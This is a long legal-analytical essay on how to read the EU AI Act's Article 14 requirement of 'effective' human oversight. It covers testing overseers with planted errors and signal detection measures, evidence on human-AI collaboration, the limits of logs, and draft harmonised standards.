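Much of Article 14 fits the design reading. In the text on the European Commission's page, paragraph 1 is about systems "designed and developed" in such a way that people "can" oversee them effectively. Paragraph 2 sets out what oversight "shall aim to" achieve, and under paragraph 4 overseers "are enabled" to do five things. None of these phrases requires anyone to catch an error. By contrast, the measures for remote biometric identification in paragraph 5 must "ensure" that nobody acts on a match before two people have confirmed it. The legislators knew how to demand a particular result, and they did so only there. (Paragraph 3 also contains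 the word "ensured", but there it refers to putting measures in place, not to their success.)

These phrases are a serious problem for the outcome reading. They do much less damage to the capability reading.

The phrase "designed and developed" means the provider has to get the design right, but one can judge a design by testing it. If a manufacturer designs a ladder to hold 150 kg, the obvious way to check is to put 150 kg on it.

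The claim that people "can" effectively oversee a tool is about what is possible, and a test can refute it. If 28 of 30 trained recruiters miss most of the tool's errors, it would be strange to insist that people can effectively oversee it because its screen is clear. The other two may show that exceptional people can do it, but the Act's standard is not based on exceptional people. Under Article 9, which requires providers to run a risk management system, a provider must consider the knowledge, experience, education and training "to be expected by the deployer", according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page. The relevant overseer is therefore someone a normal customer would assign.

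"Enabled" can mean that a person has the means to do something or that she is actually able to do it. A legend beside the score gives recruiters a means of interpreting it, but if most of them still misread the score, they are not able to "correctly interpret" it, as point (c) requires. The stronger meaning fits the list better because the list includes understanding, which a provider cannot simply hand over. Laux and Ruschemeier's argument that somebody has to check whether overseers really are aware of automation bias also supports this meaning.

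The verb "aim" is the clearest obstacle to the outcome reading, because a measure can aim to prevent harm and still fail. But the verb does not cover measures that nobody had reason to think would work. If the software company knows from its own trials that recruiters ignore a warning, it can hardly claim that the warning aims to prevent discrimination.

The timing of the assessment also suggests, at least at first sight, that the law judges design. Under Article 9(8), providers must test a high-risk system before they put it on the market. Nobody has used it for real decisions by then, so outcomes in use cannot determine whether it may first be sold. They can still matter later, because Article 14(1) covers the whole period in which the system is in use. A tool that recruiters could oversee at launch may be unmanageable two years and several updates later.

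### The adverb and the purpose

The EDPS warns that adding a person to a decision-making process "does not inherently ensure better outcomes", so "effectively" presumably requires more than a person with an override button.

Sterz and colleagues read the effectiveness requirement as a minimum threshold. Oversight measures must be *capable* of mitigating risk, and the five abilities in paragraph 4 indicate whether they are. A provider could therefore enable all five and still fall below the threshold. This is close to the capability reading, although they do not require tests. They expect the courts to decide whether a particular arrangement reaches the threshold, and they consider this one of the courts' main tasks in the coming years.

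Under Baum and Laux's definition, an overseer has to be prepared and in a position to substantially reduce the risks, but does not need to have reduced any yet. This does not require a good outcome, although they describe the question under Article 14 as whether a human "was effective as an overseer", which sounds like a question about outcomes. They also acknowledge that there is no ground truth for what is "safe enough", which is a problem for every reading except perhaps the weakest version of the design reading.

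The purpose in paragraph 2 seems to favour outcomes more strongly. If oversight exists to prevent or minimise risks, an arrangement that doesn't reduce them has failed. However, paragraph 2 covers only risks from the system's intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Suppose a store manager secretly lets his teenage son do the recruiter's job for a week. If the son fails to correct the tool's wrongful rejections, that is almost no evidence about the tool. Anyone who judges oversight by its outcomes would have to exclude such harm. What remains is roughly the harm that would occur with ordinary overseers in foreseeable conditions, which makes the outcome reading almost the same as the capability reading.

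Another argument comes from the general EU law principle of *effet utile*, or practical effect. When a provision allows several interpretations, the Court of Justice tends to prefer one that preserves the provision's practical effect. If a provider could comply with Article 14 by setting up oversight that nearly always fails, the article would achieve very little. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that without concrete and testable standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, because an organisation can always justify it in hindsight as the best possible one.

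But the principle helps only to choose among meanings that the words allow, so it cannot turn "can be effectively overseen" into "are effectively overseen". It also counts somewhat against the outcome reading, because a provider that learns whether it has complied only from later harm cannot use the rule to improve its design beforehand. Under that reading, the provider would also need to know which outcomes count. One question in the same paper is whether a fairness monitor has succeeded if it detects only one kind of unfairness, and the answer isn't obvious.

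### Testing and residual risk under Article 9

Article 9 contains the best textual argument for the capability reading. Under paragraph 6, testing must ensure that high-risk systems comply with "the requirements set out in this Section", which include Article 14. Under paragraph 8, the provider must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. A probabilistic threshold cannot be applied to the mere presence of an override button. Together, these rules require the provider to test whether people can effectively oversee the system and to decide beforehand what would count as success.

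A provider could test point (e) well without involving any overseers, for example by measuring whether the stop function halts the system within two seconds in 99.9% of attempts. That would not test points (a) to (c), which concern what people understand, remain aware of and interpret. The only direct way to find out whether recruiters misread a score is to show it to some recruiters. However, Article 9 does not mention human participants, so a provider with an ordinary product might persuade an authority that existing research on similar screens is enough. This would be harder with a new kind of system.

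Under paragraph 3, Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through adequate technical information. The software company does not have to prevent every customer from understaffing its HR department, but it must consider the "presumable context" of use. If it knows that recruiters usually have a minute for each file, a test that gives them ten minutes is poor evidence of how well they will oversee the system in practice.

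The risk that remains after oversight cannot show by itself whether the oversight is effective, so assessing that risk does not replace testing the overseers. Article 9(5) requires the provider's measures to leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable", but this risk depends on both the system and the overseer. Suppose two ranking tools each process 2,000 applications. The first makes 5 errors, and the recruiter corrects one. The second makes 200, and its recruiter corrects 180. Only 4 errors remain with the first tool, compared with 20 with the second, even though the first recruiter caught 20% of the errors and the second caught 90%. A provider could even use its system's low error rate to hide that nobody is able to check it.

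On balance, Article 14(1) seems to set a standard of capability. Ordinary overseers with suitable training and support must be able to recognise enough of the system's errors and act on them in foreseeable conditions of use. The text sets no number for "enough", which depends on the risk. Article 9 governs how the provider must check this before the sale. If the software company never tests a tool that recruiters can in fact oversee very well, it breaches Article 9 but probably not Article 14.

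No authority or court can have enforced Article 14 yet under any of these readings, because the article does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. In the passenger-data judgment, the Court of Justice required human review of error-prone matches but set no limit on false matches. That is at least compatible with using outcomes as evidence without setting a target for them, but the judgment concerns a different law, so it would be a mistake to read much more into it.

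### Evidence before anyone relies on oversight

Green (2021) would require more than Article 9 does. He proposes to make institutions, rather than individual overseers, the main safeguard against harmful government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and support any proposed human oversight with empirical evidence. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. The benefits agency, rather than the claimants, would thus carry the burden of proof and would have to show that its clerks can correct wrong fraud scores.

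The argument for this order is strong where oversight is the reason for accepting a risky system. If a ministry defends an unreliable fraud score by pointing out that a clerk reviews it, the defence depends on a factual claim about clerks, and the ministry should be able to support it. But requiring evidence can also do harm by delaying a system that would reduce errors. Suppose clerks treat 8 in 100 claimants wrongly when working alone, and would treat 3 in 100 wrongly when using the system. Every month spent collecting evidence then leaves more people with the worse process. This favours comparing the system with the existing process in a small trial over skipping the evidence.

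The Act does part of what Green proposes. It requires tests before a system is sold, but the provider runs them, and a test with clerks in one town does not show that clerks in another can oversee the system. Articles 9 and 14 do not require public approval or an assessment of whether an algorithm is suitable for the decision.

Others wanted more about testing in the Act itself. Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, proposed that Article 14 acknowledge that people often struggle to assess algorithmic recommendations. He also wanted every high-risk application to be tested empirically for whether human oversight is suitable for preventing harm, and decision-makers to get feedback on their past decisions. The piece in The Parliament Magazine called for randomised controlled trials as part of the assessment before sale. It argued that nobody should use a system in its current form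 if a trial showed that human oversight could not prevent its biases.

The final text of Article 14 does not mention randomised trials or explicitly require testing each application with overseers. These omissions are weak evidence that providers need not test oversight at all, because Article 9 already requires tests of compliance with the whole section, which includes Article 14. They better support the narrower conclusion that the Act does not require a randomised trial every time. The magazine also objects that the Act presupposes effective oversight. That is only partly fair, because the final text makes effective oversight a requirement, so a system that nobody can oversee effectively does not comply.

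### What the Act does with outcomes after the sale

The Act's requirements for deployers produce evidence about how well a system works once people are using it. According to the European Commission's page, deployers must monitor the system under Article 26(5) and immediately report serious incidents, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities.

Article 72, as published on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, requires the provider to have its own monitoring system, which must actively collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to evaluate the AI system's "continuous compliance" with the requirements for high-risk systems, which include Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155* page, this monitoring should let providers use experience to improve their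 systems and design process, or take corrective action in time, so the provider monitors outcomes to learn about the design.

A provider can often tell better than any deployer whether a tool's design is causing people to miss its errors, because the provider can compare customers. Suppose ten supermarket chains use the ranking tool. If recruiters miss 85% of the errors at one chain and about 25% at the other nine, the cause is probably something at that chain, such as its staffing. If recruiters miss about 85% at all ten chains, despite different training and workloads, the tool is the likelier cause.

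Some of the evidence will be missing where it is most needed. The duties in Articles 26(5) and 72 do not cover the sensitive operational data of law-enforcement deployers, although a wrong output in policing can lead to an arrest. Banks that follow the internal-governance rules of financial services law are treated as meeting the monitoring duty in Article 26(5), but those rules may not produce any data on what overseers miss. Deployers must keep logs for at least six months. A longer period may suit the system's purpose, but a deployer that stops at the minimum could delete the record of a parole decision years before anyone learns how the prisoner would have behaved.

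The Commission can fill part of this gap. It must adopt guidance on providers' monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before Article 14 first applies. If the template included the number of errors overseers correct and the number they miss, providers would have to collect these figures, and the dispute between the readings would matter somewhat less in practice.

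National market surveillance authorities police products on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 79* page, as the text stood in April 2026, an authority with sufficient reason to believe that an AI system presents a risk must evaluate whether the system complies with all the Act's requirements. If it doesn't, the authority must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. The risk triggers the evaluation, but the result depends on whether the system complies. For example, an authority that hears of 50 wrongful benefit cuts has reason to examine the officers' screen, but may find that the screen was fine and that the agency had assigned oversight to untrained staff.

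Article 82 goes further by covering systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 82* page, the authority must require the operator to take all appropriate measures to remove the risk without undue delay. The Commission then reviews the national measures and decides whether they are justified.

Article 82 lets an authority demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The article is some evidence against the outcome reading, though it doesn't refute it. If a provider breached Article 14 every time overseers failed to reduce the harm from its system, far fewer systems would be both compliant and dangerous. Article 82 would still apply to dangers that no overseer could reduce and to public interests other than health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 82 also weakens the practical argument for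 the outcome reading, because the authority can demand changes when the results are bad even if nobody has broken a rule.

### Who would be in breach

Two cases show how the result can depend on whether the law judges design or outcomes. In the first, the ranking tool shows the relevant part of the CV next to each score and lets the recruiter override the score with one click. According to its instructions, one person can check 60 files a day. In the provider's tests, 30 recruiters corrected 80% of the errors, but the supermarket's recruiter, who is trained and has full authority, corrects only 15 of 100 errors.

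In the second case, a benefits system shows the officer only a fraud score. To restore a payment, he must write to the provider. After 1,000 cases, nobody knows of any claimant who has wrongly lost money.

| | Well-designed tool, most errors missed | Poorly designed system, no harm so far |
|---|---|---|
| Design reading | Provider complies; the chain may be in breach | Provider is in breach from the start |
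| Capability reading | Provider complies if its tests reflected normal use; the chain may be in breach | Provider is in breach if ordinary officers could not recognise and correct errors |
| Outcome reading | Provider is in breach | Nobody can show a breach yet |

With the ranking tool, whether the chain has broken the law depends on why the recruiter misses so much. If she gets 300 files a day, the chain is ignoring the provider's instructions, which breaches Article 26(1), and is probably also denying her the "necessary support". The provider has done nothing wrong under the design and capability readings, but under the outcome reading it would be in breach because of the chain's staffing, which it cannot change. The outcome standard could not simply be applied to the chain instead, because Article 26 does not contain the word "effectively". The strongest objection to the outcome reading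 seems to be that it would hold the wrong company responsible.

If the chain gives her 60 files a day and follows every instruction, something else must be the cause. She may be bad at the job, and figures from other chains would help to show that. Or perhaps a quarter of the files in the provider's test contained an error, compared with one in 20 at the supermarket, so the test participants were more alert than anyone would be at work.

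In that event, nobody is in breach under the design reading, because the screen and the instructions look as good as before. Under the capability reading, however, the tool does not meet Article 14 and perhaps never did, since ordinary recruiters cannot oversee it in normal conditions. Fining a provider that tested its tool in good faith would be harsh, and an authority could reasonably take that testing into account. But the provider would still have to improve the tool or restrict its use, which seems like the right result.

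In the benefits case, the absence of harm proves little about oversight. If all 1,000 scores were right, the officer had nothing to correct. A strict outcome reading, under which oversight is effective only if it reduces harm, would count even the best overseer of a faultless system as ineffective. Treating the absence of harm as success avoids this problem, but it also counts oversight as effective when harm was avoided by luck. If the system wrongly stops one payment in every 1,000 cases on average, the chance of no wrongful stops in the first 1,000 cases is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 100,000 cases a year, the same system would harm about 100 people annually. Some people may also have lost money already without complaining.

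The design and capability readings both allow an authority to act before that happens. The provider sold a system without a usable override and without the information an officer needs to recognise a mistake. Those defects remain even if the scores have been correct so far. The agency may have complied with Article 26(2) by assigning a competent officer. But if he tells his manager that he cannot tell right scores from wrong ones, the agency may have reason to consider that the system presents a risk. If it does, it must report the risk and suspend the system's use. The authority can also begin its evaluation before anyone is harmed, because the EU's definition of a product presenting a risk refers to its potential to cause unacceptable harm.

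## How effectiveness can be tested

If Article 14 requires ordinary overseers to be able to recognise enough of a system's errors, someone has to test whether they can. Langer, Lazar and Baum describe methods ranging from checklists to experiments in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* Checklists are cheap, but an organisation can pass one with oversight that doesn't work. Experiments are expensive and their results may not hold in another workplace, but they measure how people perform.

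### One tool, two tests

An auditor's checklist for the supermarket's ranking tool might contain these questions:

- Does the recruiter know that people tend to trust such outputs too much?
- Has she had training on what the tool can and cannot do?
- Is there a button that lets her override a score?
- Do the instructions say how many files one person can check in a day, and does the chain keep to that number?

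The first three questions resemble examples in the paper, which come almost directly from Article 14. The answer to all four could be yes even if the recruiter misses nearly every error. Adding questions helps find more defects, and Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that one could keep adding them forever, for instance about her skills or the length of her shifts. But questions about her working conditions can't measure how many errors she catches, however many are added.

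A trial of the same tool could work as follows. The provider finds 40 recruiters like those its customers would assign. Each checks 60 applications a day for five days, and the provider plants an error in 15 of the 300. Half of the recruiters, picked at random, see only the score, while the others also see the relevant part of the CV. Before the trial, a panel agrees on the right answers and the provider writes down what would count as success, such as correcting at least 70% of the errors and changing no more than 1% of the correct scores. Afterward, the provider compares both rates between the two groups.

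This trial takes 200 working days of recruiters' time, plus the work of people who know how to run such studies. The result may have little bearing on a hospital that uses the tool to hire nurses, and the provider may have to repeat the trial after retraining the tool. Langer, Lazar and Baum do not specify how often this would be necessary. They suggest combining the methods, using an experiment when a checklist does not give a clear enough result.

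However, a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. It seems better to use checklists to reject systems and trials to approve them. A tool with a broken override fails the checklist and needs no trial, but one that passes every item still needs a trial to show that people can use it. A small provider that cannot spare 200 working days could perhaps run a smaller trial and rely on published research for the rest of the evidence. This is one reason the paper calls for good meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies.

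### Hits, misses and false alarms

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory to decide what a trial should count. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* describes this framework as widely used to evaluate human operators, machines and combinations of the two. For an overseer, the signal is a wrong output. Overriding it is a hit, and letting it stand is a miss. Overriding a correct output is a false alarm, and letting it stand is a correct rejection.

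Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. The overseer catches 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly overrides 5% of the correct ones.

| | Output wrong (200) | Output correct (9,800) |
|---|---|---|
| She overrides it | 120 hits | 490 false alarms |
| She lets it stand | 80 misses | 9,310 correct rejections |

Assuming that every hit leads to the right decision, she removes 120 errors and introduces 490. That leaves 570 wrong decisions, compared with 200 from the system alone. A 5% false-alarm rate adds this many errors because there are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one. If both kinds of error do equal harm, her review reduces harm only if her false-alarm rate is below 120/9,800, or about 1.2%.

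There are two ways for her rates to change. One is that she becomes better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones, which is her sensitivity. The other is that she becomes more or less willing to intervene on the same evidence, which Langer and colleagues call response bias. One can picture her as feeling some degree of suspicion about each output and overriding it when the suspicion passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the false alarms, but also the hits. The usual measure of sensitivity is

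d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a position on the normal distribution. Here z(0.60) is about 0.25 and z(0.05) about −1.64, so d′ is about 1.9.

With that sensitivity, telling her to be more cautious has limited benefit. In the standard model, in which suspicion varies equally for correct and wrong outputs, if both kinds of error are equally serious, she would do best with a threshold at which she overrides only about 0.13% of the correct outputs. She would then catch about 14% of the wrong ones, removing 27 errors and introducing 13. That leaves 186 wrong decisions, only 14 fewer than the system makes alone. If access to the case files raised her d′ to 3, she would remove 116 errors and introduce 25 at the best threshold, leaving 109. When errors are rare, most of the possible gain therefore has to come from better sensitivity.

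### When one error is worse than the other

The two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. According to *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, a false alarm in pill dispensing may cause a minor disruption, while a miss could lead to a dispensing error. The next table uses the original overseer's 80 misses and 490 false alarms, and counts the harm of one mistaken override as 1.

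| Harm of a wrong output that stands | Total harm without her | Total harm with her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 570 |
| 4 | 800 | 810 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 1,290 |

Her oversight reduces total harm only if a wrong output does more than about 4.1 times (490/120) as much damage as a mistaken override. If a wrong output does ten times as much damage, her oversight reduces total harm by about 35%, and it would still reduce harm at any false-alarm rate below about 12%.

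The same performance can therefore pass or fail depending on a ratio that no experiment can determine. Under Article 14(2), the relevant harm is to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a provider should not treat the cost of staff time the same as a lost income. The provider should also set the ratio before the trial. Otherwise, a provider with these results could decide afterwards that misses are five times as bad.

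### What 50 planted errors can show

Real errors are often too rare to test oversight in a trial, and testers may not know where they are. Planting errors solves both problems, but a small number of them gives only a rough estimate of the hit rate. If a recruiter finds 40 of 50 planted errors, her observed hit rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. If the provider had promised at least 75%, this result would neither confirm nor refute the promise. It would take roughly 250 planted errors to narrow the interval to about five percentage points on either side.

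Measuring the false-alarm rate takes even more data, because small differences in it matter so much. Suppose the recruiter also sees 200 correct outputs and wrongly overrides two. Her rate is 1%, just below the 1.2% at which the overseer in the example broke even, but the interval runs from about 0.3% to 3.6%. With 12 false alarms in 2,000 correct outputs, the interval would run from about 0.3% to 1.1%, and one could be fairly confident that her rate was below 1.2%. Reviewing 2,000 outputs at 60 files a day would take one person more than 33 working days.

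These intervals treat each decision as independent, which fails when several people take part. Suppose five recruiters each see ten planted errors, and four find all ten while the fifth finds none. The total is again 40 of 50, but all ten misses come from one recruiter, which matters a great deal to the applicants she reviews. A provider that wants to know how well ordinary overseers perform needs to test many overseers as well as many errors, and should report how much the overseers differ.

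The kind of error planted in a test also matters. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10. The correct mark was 8 in some versions and 2 in others. Some teachers were told that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI system had. When the mark was too low, the teachers' own marks were 22% further from the correct one if they were told it came from the AI rather than a colleague. When it was too high, the stated source made no significant difference. A test that planted only generous marks would have missed the problem. The size of the effect may differ in a school, because each teacher marked one invented case with nothing at stake for a real student, but tests should still include errors in both directions. A benefits agency, for example, should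 plant payments wrongly made as well as payments wrongly stopped.

An agency can also plant errors in everyday work, provided it removes them before they affect anyone. If a system errs once in 2,000 outputs and the agency plants one error in every 100, the officer sees about 21 times as many errors as he otherwise would, and is probably more alert. The results would be misleading if the agency planted errors for a week and then stopped. If it keeps planting them, the added alertness becomes part of the oversight, and the test measures how well he does under his normal working conditions.

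Planting errors can only test whether human overseers catch the kinds of failure that somebody has foreseen, so it doesn't replace independent checks of a random sample of real cases.

### Better than the system, or better than the person

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which the overseers' success depends on what their performance is compared with. In the trial, 48 participants, over a third of them final-year medical students and the rest physicians, classified 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help. They had read that the system was 96% accurate, but it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten.

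The participants' accuracy fell from about 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. Only six of the 48 reported afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. Half had given their own judgement of each sound before seeing the AI's. These first judgements stayed about equally accurate throughout, so the participants were giving up correct answers after seeing the AI's. Judging first did not improve performance overall, and in the last ten cases this group was less accurate than the other (52% against 65%). This counts against the idea that recording an overseer's own view protects her from a bad output. But this was a single laboratory study, and the researchers had also paired the sounds with the wrong pictures in the last ten cases.

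Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful oversight. The first is that the person and the system together perform better than the system alone. The second is that they perform at least as well as the person alone. In the first ten cases, the participants failed the first standard because they scored 81%, below the system's 90%. In the other 30, they met the first standard by outperforming a poor system, but failed the second because they did worse than they would have done without the system.

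The first standard is closer to the aim of Article 14(2), but it is very easy to pass when the system is bad, because anyone who sometimes ignores a system that is always wrong will improve on it. A hospital deciding whether to use the system at all should also apply the second standard.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) made the same comparisons by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported them as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by their standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). If scores had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the second figure would mean a loss of 2.3 points.

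The average combines two opposite effects, and the difference matters for oversight. The combination beat both people and the AI when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. With the same design and an equally accurate AI, people classifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

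Most of that evidence predates generative AI. The same three researchers have since built an automated review that AI agents keep up to date. As of October 2026, it covers 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. In it, people with AI again outperform people alone (g = 0.53) and again fall short of the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35) (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 by hand at each stage. Still, the pattern held even though the studies and the technology were almost entirely different.

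The experiments may have given people little chance to improve. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants were told the right answers as they went along. When the AI explained its outputs, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone without this feedback (g = −0.31), but tended to do better with it (g = 0.30, though the interval includes zero). No experiment had varied the feedback itself, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. A provider could test whether feedback helps people use its own tool by giving it to half of the recruiters in its trial.

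An authority cannot use any of these averages to determine whether a particular system complies with Article 14. They combine very different tasks, and the performance they measure may be speed or quality, with no extra weight given to the errors that hurt people most. They are still a reason not to presume that a person improves the results, especially when the system is more accurate than that person.

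### Where nobody agrees on the right answer

Hits and false alarms can be identified only if someone can tell which outputs are wrong. This is feasible for a heart murmur. Langer and colleagues note that judging fairness first requires choosing a standard, and the same override can be a hit under one standard and a false alarm under another.

Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people apply, and a panel considers 50 of the younger and 30 of the older applicants qualified. The ranking tool selects 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified applicants in each group, so it selects 50 younger and 38 older people. This is fair if fairness means that equally qualified people have equal chances whatever their age, but unfair if it means that the same percentage of each group is selected. A recruiter who reports the tool for discrimination has detected an error under the second standard but raised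 a false alarm under the first. A trial cannot determine which she did, and no useful adjustment to the tool will satisfy both standards when the groups have different shares of qualified applicants.

The provider can choose a standard before the trial and disclose it. The result is then meaningful, but only to people who accept that standard, and EU non-discrimination law limits which standards the provider may choose. Alternatively, the provider can test recruiters on cases where nearly everyone would agree. For example, it could plant pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's age and have the tool score them differently. A recruiter who sees both and notices nothing has missed an error on almost any view of fairness. However, this approach leaves out disputed cases, which an overseer may handle badly even after doing well on the obvious ones.

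### What a log can prove

Plain logs, which a deployer may offer as evidence to avoid paying for a trial, have the same weakness as an override rate. In the worked example, the log would contain 610 overrides and 9,390 accepted outputs, but it would not show that only 120 of the overrides were right or that 80 of the accepted outputs were wrong.

Logs can disprove oversight more easily than they can prove it. For example, time stamps can show that an officer had no time to read a file before approving it. A six-minute gap between two approvals is much weaker evidence that the officer did read the file, because the officer may have been doing something else.

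It is also hard to prove from a log that a person could have intervened. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a record can establish such a fact only if it identifies events by the relevant legal category and contains the relation on which the answer depends. Suppose a log shows that the system stopped a payment at 10:42 and that an officer was logged in. To establish that the officer could have prevented the stop, the log must also show that he had the authority to override the system at that moment and how long he had before the stop took effect. Making the log tamper-proof would protect its existing contents but would not add this information.

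The gap can be wider with AI agents. In Janssen's example, one agent may read confidential papers about a company deal, and another may send messages to a trading desk. A log of permitted actions shows that both agents performed their tasks, but not whether information from the papers was included in a message.

The argument is convincing because nobody can learn a fact from a record that doesn't contain it. Whether it matters in practice depends on what real logs contain, and Janssen has planned an experiment with expert panels but hasn't yet reported results. He doesn't claim that the Act requires this kind of record, or that having one makes oversight effective.

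Logs are much more informative when combined with planted errors. If the agency knows which 50 of last month's cases it altered, it can see from the log how many the officer corrected and how long he took.

### The draft standards and the presumption of conformity

Most providers would rather follow a recognised standard than devise their own trial, and European standards bodies are writing several for the AI Act at the Commission's request. In April 2026, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) still described prEN 18229-1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. The draft that went out for comment in May covers only logging, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Oversight now has its own draft, prEN 18229-3. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) dates its German publication to 7 August 2026, with comments open until 7 October.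 There was no sign of a final version by December 2026.

DIN's published table of contents for the oversight draft suggests that the draft is more than a checklist. It has clauses on how quickly a person must react, on what to do when real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and on overload. It treats retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring as different types of measures, and has separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. Another clause is titled "Testing for automation bias".

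No heading mentions a minimum hit rate or any other performance threshold. A clause could still set one, but a single number for every system seems unlikely, because DIN describes the document as not specific to any sector. A rate that is good enough for a ranking tool could be too low for a surgical robot. It would make more sense for the standard to have providers set and justify their own thresholds, as Article 9 already requires for testing.

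An international draft, ISO/IEC 42105, was open for comment until 16 February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025). Its title includes the phrase "guidance for human oversight of AI systems". Guidance normally recommends things without requiring them, so the draft is unlikely to set a binding threshold.

The European drafts matter more because of the presumption of conformity. Under Article 40 of the Act, once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, the law presumes that a high-risk system which follows it meets the Act's requirements, as far as the standard covers them. Providers can comply in another way, but they then have to demonstrate compliance themselves. An annex to the oversight draft lists the requirements the draft aims to cover. If the final version covered the override but not whether people understand the scores, for instance, the presumption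 would not extend to Article 14(4)(c).

An authority can still rebut the presumption, and a well-run trial would be strong evidence for doing so. But if the standard required little more than documents, the burden of finding out whether oversight works would shift from the provider, which profits from the system, to the authority. The clause on testing for automation bias is therefore especially important, though even a demanding version would cover only one reason why overseers miss errors.

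The presumption concerns the system, so it also doesn't protect the supermarket chain. The chain's own duties under Article 26 remain the same whichever standard the software company followed.

Nannini and colleagues report that the standards bodies aimed to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2026. Article 14 applies to the ranking tool from 2 December 2027. A provider that waits until the oversight standard is cited in the Official Journal may therefore have less than a year to recruit overseers, plant test errors and fix any problems found in the trial.
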